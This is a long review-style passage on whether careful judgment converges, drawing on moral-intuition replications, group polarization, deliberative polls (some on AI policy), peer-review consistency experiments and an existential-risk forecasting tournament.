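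The 2012 result has not replicated well. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene*, describes two later attempts that failed to reproduce it. One, by Attie and Knobe with about 300 people, found averages of 3.19 and 2.99, a difference that could easily be chance. The other found a slightly lower average among people who did the puzzles first. Paxton's own group reproduced the effect in 2014 with a different dilemma. However, the *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* page in FORRT's replication register lists two replications of the 2012 study and classes both as failures.

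In the second experiment, participants read about consensual sex between adult siblings, followed by a strong or weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had time to think about it. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment: Two Preregistered Replications* (2022) tested this with Czech students, who had either no extra time or two minutes to think. In one replication, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time made a difference. In the other, with 717, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, regardless of how much time students had. Perhaps the effect appears only in some populations, but these samples were much larger than the original one.

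More recent evidence suggests that reflection might even push verdicts the other way. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), writing for PsyPost, describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This fits the 2015 trolley experiment, where people told to reflect judged Push and Drop more harshly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that individuals do sometimes change their minds when they hear a good counterargument or notice a conflict with a principle they hold. But these experiments provide little evidence that a few more minutes of thought reliably move people towards one moral theory.

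### Does instability make moral judgment unreliable?

Critics of relying on intuitions argue that two incompatible verdicts on the same act can't both be right, so if nothing else shows which one is wrong, we shouldn't trust either. Suppose that each dilemma has one right answer and that people reverse 14% of their verdicts between two sessions. Each reversal involves one right verdict and one wrong one. Across both sessions, 93% of verdicts are therefore right if all the unreversed ones are right, and only 7% are right if all the unreversed ones are wrong. The reversal rate limits accuracy to 93% but doesn't show whether the stable verdicts are right.

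Defenders of philosophical intuition often reply that experiments on ordinary people reveal little about trained philosophers, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. In their experiments, philosophers' intuitions were different but no better. Whether people imagined themselves or someone else facing a dilemma biased philosophers and non-philosophers to about the same degree, though in different directions. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that personality still predicted judgments among experts on free will. Retesting might not reveal this kind of bias, because each expert could give the same answer every time.

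A better reply is that a questionnaire doesn't test philosophers' skill. Kauppinen argues in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers the scenarios. A philosopher writing about a case may compare it with dozens of others over several months and answer objections from colleagues, which is very different from thinking for 98 seconds. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have some sympathy with this reply, and would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, to change her verdict with the order of the cases. But they have yet to find a level of expertise at which the order effect shrinks.

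The order of cases might also affect what people notice. The philosopher Sam Rickless suggests, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, that seeing Push first draws attention to flipping a switch being an action too, while seeing Switch first draws attention to the diversion of an existing threat. Both facts could be morally relevant. If so, the order should stop affecting verdicts once people have seen every case. In 2012, the philosophers had all seen the same cases by the time they judged the doctrine of the double effect, and the order still affected their verdicts, but that result failed to replicate. A more direct test would be to let philosophers revise both ratings after seeing both cases, and to ask them again a month later.

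Even if individual philosophers do settle on a view, that view may depend on the order in which their field first met the cases. Michael Otsuka raised this possibility in 2008 about variants in which the side track loops back. Many moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley in these cases, and Otsuka wondered whether this is because they first met such a case alongside Switch. He showed undergraduates a case like Push, followed by a looping case of his own, and most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one person was wrong in both. This evidence is only suggestive, because it came from a show of hands and concerned a different looping case. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

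## Does discussion bring a group to a stable view?

Discussion exposes people to arguments they didn't already know, and it can move a group towards an extreme rather than towards the middle. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked people how much risk they would advise someone to take, for example in leaving a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company. Groups that discussed the question recommended more risk than their members had on average beforehand. In later experiments, groups whose members leaned towards caution became more cautious.

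In what psychologists call group polarization, members of a group come out of a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. The name is slightly misleading, because the group moves together in one direction rather than splitting into two camps.

### Like-minded groups

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Everyone recorded their opinions privately before and after. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

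Disagreement shrank within the Boulder groups, so someone who watched only those groups might have concluded that discussion was leading people to a settled answer, while an observer in Colorado Springs could have concluded the same about the opposite answer. The study doesn't show that the difference between the cities came only from whom people talked with, since people in the two cities disagreed from the start. The study is also small, and because members of a group influence one another, 63 people in a handful of groups provide less evidence than 63 independent opinions would.

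In a much larger study, *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) put more than 3,000 jury-eligible people into more than 500 mock juries. The jurors first judged individually how severely to punish a defendant, then discussed the case and agreed on a verdict. When the verdict was a sum of money, it was systematically higher than the median of the jurors' earlier figures. In 27% of juries, it was at least as high as the highest of those figures. For example, if six jurors had started with amounts between $100,000 and $2 million, such a jury would have awarded $2 million or more, which a compromise between them could not produce.

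When juries rated the punishment on a numerical scale instead, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones, which is consistent with group polarization. Schkade and colleagues attribute the upward shift in dollar awards to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants to raise the award can say that a large company would barely notice the current figure, and it is hard to think of an equally simple reply. Whether a jury moved up or down therefore depended partly on a feature of the process, the units in which it had to express its verdict.

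### Why groups move outwards

One explanation of group polarization is that like-minded people pool a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a policy and ten against, and each member of a group that leans in favour knows four for and two against. If the members know different arguments, their discussion might bring up all ten in favour but only three or four against, because people mostly mention arguments that support their view. Each member then has good reason, given what they have heard, to become more confident, but is mistaken in treating those arguments as a fair sample.

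Social comparison could produce the same movement without any new arguments. Many people like to think they hold the view their group admires at least as firmly as other members do. Someone who believes they care unusually strongly about the environment may discover that everyone else in the room cares just as much, and take a stronger position to keep that self-image. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found substantial evidence for both explanations.

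If arguments cause the movement, it should stop when the group runs out of new ones, and a newcomer with arguments for the other side could reverse it. If social comparison causes it, a person's position depends on who else is in the group, so it might settle in one group and start moving again when the person joins another.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin first described the deliberative poll in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together for discussion, and ask the same questions again. Participants receive a briefing, checked by advisers with opposing views, that sets out arguments for and against each proposal. Moderators try to cover both sides in small-group discussions, and each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree. Nobody has to vote in front of the others or announce a decision,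 and the final questionnaire is confidential.

The design should therefore weaken both causes of group polarization. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues tested this in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), using America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants stayed in the same group of about 13 throughout. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without the briefing or discussions.

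Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals. On each of these, at least 15% of one party had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party had chosen the opposite end, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as those at their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. On 20, they either moved significantly closer together compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed, or ended up on the same side.

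| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.52 → 5.72 | 1.87 → 1.84 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
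| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.49 → 2.96 | 8.08 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Some of these changes are very large for a single weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who supported the savings bonds fell from 62% to 21%. But the gap between the parties sometimes narrowed because both moved in the same direction, rather than towards the middle. Democrats became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, and Republicans moved further the same way. On the savings bonds, both parties moved towards opposition.

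People who had started at 0 or 10 came closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this narrowing would happen without discussion, because random variation can only move an answer of 0 up or an answer of 10 down. The control group should show the same effect, but when Fishkin, Siu and colleagues compared the two groups, the narrowing among participants was still significant on all 26 proposals.

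### Ten months later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's ratings of the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average scores were as follows.

| Issue area | Before the weekend | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
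| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

By July, less than a third of the shift on immigration remained, and about a sixth of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Opinions on health care had hardly moved back, but the coronavirus pandemic had begun in the meantime and might have affected anyone's views on it. Overall, there seems to be no lasting effect on participants' policy opinions when they are compared with the control group.

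The scores also give reason to doubt that the design prevented group polarization. All five averages began on the liberal side of the midpoint, and four moved further that way over the weekend, as they would if the group were drifting towards its initial leaning. The parties could still end up closer under such a drift if Republicans moved more than Democrats. The midpoint is only a rough guide, since it depends on which proposals make up the score. The economy is also a clear exception, because opinions there moved right by more than they moved left on health care and the environment combined.

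Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues argue that the return to earlier opinions doesn't undermine the poll, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the issues are fresh and they have heard both sides. Afterwards, they say, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. Their reply is fair, because the July survey added time but no further deliberation, so it was probably a less careful evaluation than the one in Dallas. The return to old opinions therefore doesn't show that careful evaluation fails to converge, but it doesn't show that the Dallas verdicts were stable either. To find that out, the researchers would have to bring the same people together for a second weekend, with new experts and a new briefing, and see whether they returned to the positions they held at the end of the first.

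One difference between the groups did last. Shortly before the November 2020 election, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* attributes this to a lasting increase in political engagement, which may have led people to connect their vote more closely with their policy views. Differences in who dropped out don't seem to explain it, since the demographic differences between the two groups stayed about the same across the surveys. The result is surprising because political scientists usually expect votes to be harder to change than opinions on policy. Whether the weekend had a lasting effect therefore depends on whether one measures voting intentions or policy opinions.

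### Polls about AI

Several recent deliberative polls have asked how companies and governments should handle AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) covers an October 2023 forum where 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should interact with humans. It also compares the changes in participants' opinions with those in a control group. For example, if support for a proposal rises by 12 percentage points among participants and by 5 in the control group, the forum's estimated effect is 7 points. This correction is especially useful in polls about AI, because news about AI can change public opinion while a poll is under way.

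The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals from Colorado's law on AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. These samples are small for measuring opinion change. With 52 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado sample could reliably detect only large shifts.

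At a forum the following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion they were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. This view is more specific than approval or rejection, and it could look like a reversal on a questionnaire that offered only those two answers.

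Participants in these forums may gain experience as well as hear arguments. The Freeman Spogli Institute at Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share of participants who had used AI rose after an international forum. In Turkey, it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Someone who tries a chatbot for the first time may change their opinion of it whatever the group says. Learning about concrete cases can also change opinions. People who did so in a controlled study by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues became more supportive of using AI in decision processes, according to a summary in *Science and Technology*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law.

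Some researchers now treat the opinions people reach in a deliberative poll as a standard for judging other kinds of influence. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading language models, and compared the resulting changes of opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls. The comparison gives researchers a way to separate beneficial from harmful persuasion without deciding for themselves which policies are right. But the standard comes from one particular process, and a different briefing or set of experts might have led the group to different opinions.

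### Which features of the design matter?

Unlike the Colorado study, America in One Room had mixed groups, gave participants balanced briefings and experts to question, and lasted for days. It also let participants disagree to the end, whereas the mock juries had to agree on a verdict. Comparing these studies can't show which difference matters most.

In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) isolated the effect of group composition by randomly assigning people in Finland who were for or against immigration to like-minded or mixed groups, all with moderators and rules for discussion. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only with other opponents. So mixed groups may not be essential if the discussion is well run. This also makes it less likely that the Colorado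 result holds for like-minded groups in general.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran a randomized experiment within a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, to measure what discussion adds to information (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). Half the participants discussed the expansion of the local airport first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers surveyed participants between the two sessions to compare people who had just discussed an issue with people who had prepared for it but not yet discussed it. Discussion only slightly changed opinions about the airport, which was already a well-known local controversy, but it changed opinions about revenue sharing much more. Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment and another as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or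 not at all.

Opinions in Dallas shifted most on immigration, even though it was already a familiar issue in 2019. Discussion plausibly has less effect on familiar issues because people have already heard most of the arguments, but Fishkin, Siu and colleagues suggest that partisans often form their views on issues like immigration without seriously considering the other side's arguments. If so, the effect of discussion depends on how many of the opposing arguments someone has already heard, and a person can follow an issue for years without hearing many.

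Farrar and colleagues also examined whether discussion makes it easier for a group to have a stable majority view. A group can lack one even if every member's opinion is fixed, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three plans A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan the group adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

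The circle can't arise if the plans can be put in order, such as a small, medium and large airport, and each person likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Discussion could make them more common by leading people to agree that the question is how big the airport should be, even if they still disagree about the best size. A group's verdict can therefore become more stable without anyone's favourite changing.

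Researchers could also isolate the effect of each design feature by running many more groups. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* considers using an automated, AI-assisted moderator to make large-scale deliberation practical. With the same moderator in thousands of groups, researchers could vary the briefing, the mix of opinions and the length of discussion one at a time.

### Discussion among people who label data

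People paid to label data, for example by marking which online comments are abusive, often disagree. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had workers discuss cases they disagreed on. The workers did a fairly objective task, deciding whether a sentence states a particular relation between the things it mentions, and a more subjective one, deciding whether a text is sarcastic. Whether discussion resolved a disagreement depended on how much the workers disagreed at first and why, and on how much they discussed the case and how well. Discussion also tended to make answers more accurate.

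Some disagreements can be settled by pointing to something in the text. If a worker has overlooked the word "not", a colleague can show it to them and the disagreement ends. Two workers can also disagree about whether exaggerated praise in a product review counts as sarcasm, even though neither has missed anything. They could agree on a definition, but another pair could just as reasonably agree on a different one. A project that requires a single label from every discussion would record both kinds of agreement in the same way, although only correcting the misreading gives much reason to expect that other workers would reach the same answer.

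Sometimes labellers lack information that none of them can supply. A comment that reads "nice work, genius" may be friendly or insulting, depending on what came before it. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, call this ambiguity and distinguish it from disagreement between people who have different perspectives or understand the task differently. Asking each person for a range instead of a single score can separate the two. If everyone gives a comment's toxicity a range of 1 to 9 out of 10, the comment is ambiguous. If half say 1 to 2 and the other half say 8 to 9, each person is fairly sure but they disagree.

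Chen and Zhang used a first round of judgments to identify ambiguous and disputed items, then added context to the ambiguous ones and discussion to the disputed ones. They tested this on ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic online comments are. Among the most uncertain 10% of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for the word pairs and 25.7% for the comments, and disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2%. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty on average but increased the other. This seems plausible because extra context can give people new things to disagree about, and discussion can make them less sure of an answer that had seemed obvious. Even with the targeted approach, most of the disagreement remained, particularly about toxicity, where people may have different standards.

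### A better average and a worse vote

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2022), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, studied groups choosing between two options, using a new experiment and data from three earlier ones. When people exchange opinions, the majority option tends to gain support, so a group whose majority starts out wrong tends to become more united around the wrong option. When people exchanged numerical estimates before voting, the vote could become less accurate while the average estimate became more accurate.

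For example, suppose five managers must decide whether to build a clinic, which is worthwhile only if it sees more than 50 patients a day. It would see 60. Three managers estimate 54 and two estimate 24, so they would vote 3–2 to build, which is the right decision. Their average estimate is 42, which is 18 too low.

The managers then tell each other their estimates, and everyone moves towards the average. Those who said 54 are more confident and come down only to 49, while those who said 24 go up to 39.

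| | Three managers | Two managers | Average | Error of the average | Vote to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 54 | 24 | 42 | 18 | 3–2 in favour |
| After the exchange | 49 | 39 | 45 | 15 | 5–0 against |

The average estimate has improved because the managers with the worst estimates moved the furthest. But the three who were right about the decision were only just above 50, and a small change took them below it. If the managers keep moving towards one another, they will all end up between 39 and 49, and the vote will stay unanimous and wrong. They would have done better to vote before sharing their estimates. A group whose majority starts out wrong would still make the wrong decision by voting early, but the narrower margin might prompt someone to check.

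## Do separate panels and opposed camps reach the same verdict?

A group that agrees after discussion may have found the right answer, or it may have settled on one of several answers it could have reached. One way to tell is to give the same case to a second group that knows nothing about the first. If careful groups keep settling on different verdicts, evaluation is path dependent. Funding agencies and scientific conferences have run such experiments to measure how much an applicant's success depends on who is on the panel.

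### Four panels, one pool of applications

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, formed four panels from 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The panels drew on a single pool of 25 real applications for cancer research. NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and the other nine only after revision, and the panels saw the original versions.

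Three members of a panel read each application in advance and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each, and everyone gave a final score. Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when scores match perfectly, 0 when they match no better than chance, and negative when they match less than chance would predict.

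| Agreement | Before, all applications | Before, discussed applications only | After, three assigned reviewers | After, whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel (average) | 0.09 | −0.22 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Agreement within panels rose sharply. On a typical application, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three assigned reviewers' scores shrank from 1.9 points to 0.9. Agreement across the whole panel was partly a product of the rules, because the other members were expected to score within the three reviewers' range or announce that they were going outside it.

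Discussion had little effect on agreement between panels, as measured by alpha. For the applications that panels discussed, alpha was about zero both before and after the meetings. Pier and colleagues conclude that the panels agreed less after discussion because alpha fell from 0.23 to −0.05, but the first figure covers all the applications and the second covers only those discussed.

A second test gives more support to their conclusion. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores was 0.71 points before discussion and 1.31 afterwards, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). This may exaggerate the effect of discussion. A panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well, so the early scores were bound to be close together. The final scores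 had no such limit, and the gap would probably have widened somewhat if the reviewers had simply scored the applications again.

Discussion could still make separate panels disagree more. Suppose each reviewer's score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If a panel averages three scores, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation falls to 1.2/√3, or about 0.7. If the three reviewers instead talk and all adopt the view of the most persuasive one, it stays at 1.2. The panel's members then agree completely, but their verdict depends more on who was chosen for the panel.

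### What a 4 means

Before they met, two of the panels gave an application with the pseudonym Molloy the same average score, 3.0, on a scale where lower numbers are better. At one panel's meeting, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the concerns they had raised were serious and that 4 was a very favourable score. One reviewer changed to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. The other panel's final average was still 3.0.

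Pier and colleagues think such exchanges explain much of the difference between panels. NIH labels the points on its scale with words such as "exceptional" and "outstanding" but leaves reviewers to decide what these mean, so each panel works out its own meanings. In another meeting, a member asked why a reviewer had given a 4 to an application he had described as average. He listed its strengths and said he would give it a 2 if the applicants fixed one weakness. She concluded that he was using the 4 to encourage them, a meaning other panels had no reason to give it.

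Reviewers changed their scores more often in panels where members challenged one another's scoring more. The correlation was 0.98, but with only four panels this is weak evidence, as Pier and colleagues acknowledge.

Local meanings can't be the whole explanation, because panels that differed only in how they used the numbers would still rank the applications in the same order. All four panels discussed two of the applications, Foster and Henry, and two panels scored Foster better while two scored Henry better. A much larger study also suggests that fixed differences in how people use a scale matter little. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and traced only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable tendencies of individual reviewers. Most of the variation depended on the particular application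 or remained unexplained. They expect clearer criteria to help only a little.

### Other funders

Pier and colleagues cite an experiment in Finland by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), which randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels and gave both panels the same 65 medical proposals. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the panels' scores after discussion agreed at 0.23, as did the averages of the reviewers' independent scores. Discussion apparently did not make the two panels more consistent with each other.

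Some panels agree more often. Australia's largest medical research funding scheme sent each of 60 early-career applications to two panels, without telling the members which applications these were. The two panels made the same decision on 83% of them, whereas random decisions with the same success rate would have matched about 57% of the time. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts judging applications for European Union research grants, both before and after they met. But only one group of about three experts judged each proposal, so this doesn't show that a second group would have agreed.

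More information doesn't necessarily help either. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, studied a Dutch competition in which "shadow" panellists scored the same applications as the regular ones. When a regular and a shadow panellist had both read the full proposals, they preferred the same one of two applications 58.9% of the time, not much better than a coin flip. When the shadow panellist had seen only the applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary, the figure was 55.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Even when both had read the full proposals, they agreed only 53.4% of the time about the quality of the proposed research, which the full text is supposed to reveal. Scientific papers seem to be only slightly easier to compare. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that, in reviews from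 46 conferences, a second reviewer shared the first one's preference between two papers 61% of the time.

Two processes can also disagree when neither has a consistent preference. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, put 140 proposals through two processes. An expert panel met to discuss the strongest proposals and recommended 11. Separately, the applicants scored one another's proposals without discussion, and the ten with the best averages won. Only three proposals won under both processes. That is more than the 0.8 expected by chance, and the panel had discussed eight of the applicants' ten winners.

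Running the applicants' process twice might not have produced much more agreement than there was between the two lists. Stafford (2025), one of the trial's researchers, presented simulations that repeated the process by resampling its reviews. On average, 5.5 of the ten winners won again, and no proposal won every time. A real repeat with new reviewers would probably have picked fewer of the same winners, because the simulations reused the original scores. Much of the difference between the two lists could therefore be due to which reviewers happened to get which proposals.

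Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, goes further and argues that no number of extra reviews would produce a stable ranking. This seems too strong. If a funder keeps drawing reviewers at random from the same population, each proposal's average score will settle, and so will the ranking unless some proposals tie. This is true even if, as Stafford suspects, reviewers judge by different standards, though the funder might run out of reviewers before the ranking settles. The more serious problem is that two populations could settle on different rankings if one cares about methods and the other about impact.

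### Two committees for one paper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran the largest experiments of this kind in 2014 and 2021, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

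| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 total counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. With or without the withdrawn papers, about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process, while most rejected papers would have been rejected again.

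The 2021 experiment is also a much larger test of whether discussion drives groups apart. The correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 when reviewers first submitted them to 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers. However, NeurIPS reviewers discuss papers online and may feel less pressure to agree than people in a meeting. The Finnish and NeurIPS results make it doubtful that discussion generally pushes panels apart, but there is little sign that it brings them together.

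Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers in charge of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of responses, they said the paper could have gone either way; in 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision; and in only 7%, they thought the other committee had been right. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so members would have had no sign from their colleagues that another committee might decide differently.

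Reviewers on the same committee may agree partly because they have influenced one another. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree, treating each score as a mixture of the paper's quality and independent noise. With four reviewers per committee, the model predicted disagreement on 21.9% of papers, lower than the 26.6% that NeurIPS observed. Huang suggests the prediction was too low because reviewers move towards each other during discussion, and the model treats the resulting agreement as information about the paper. But adding randomness to the final decision raised the prediction to 25.7%, so unpredictable decisions by senior reviewers could also explain most of the gap.

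Huang applied the method to another machine-learning conference, ICLR, and produced exploratory estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. According to Huang, the two NeurIPS experiments were the only direct measurements as of October 2026.

Even perfect agreement would not show that committees choose the best papers. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would always agree. They attribute about half the variation in reviewers' scores to personal opinion, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer marks. Scores for the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014 had no significant correlation with citations seven years later, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores were cited more. Reviewers therefore seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking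 good ones, which fits the finding that a second committee is more likely to repeat a rejection than an acceptance.

The same caution applies to AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026), which presents an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, found that committees of language models disagreed less often than human committees. Agreement was especially high between models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which may share blind spots.

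### Four months of argument

A few hours may be too short for separate groups to converge. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people with different views four months in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting short-term events, and 89 experts, mostly on the risks in question, estimated the probability of various disasters. The tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's accuracy.

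*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts after further debate. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that "neither side materially moved the other's views". Starting in like-minded groups may have hardened people's opinions before they met the other side, but the tournament had no comparison group that started out mixed.

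In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The project defined an AI catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The estimates below are from 2023 and are not a current assessment of the risk.

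| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

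The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. It isn't clear that argument led them to change their estimates, since three of the six members who lowered theirs said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

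The Forecasting Research Institute considered four explanations. One was that participants hadn't tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. It found moderate evidence against this, because participants worked for 25 to 100 hours each and could summarise the other side's arguments well.

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

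Answering a question that matters a great deal to both sides may still do little to close the gap between them. Suppose both groups see a 20% chance of a finding that would raise the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 45% and the sceptics' from 1% to 4%. Without the finding, their estimates would fall to 20% and 0.25%. The gap would be 41 points with the finding and 19.75 points without it. Weighted by the 20% and 80% probabilities, that averages 24 points, the same as the initial gap. As long as the concerned group's estimate stays higher whether or not the finding occurs, the gap can be expected to shrink only if the groups also disagree about how likely the finding is.

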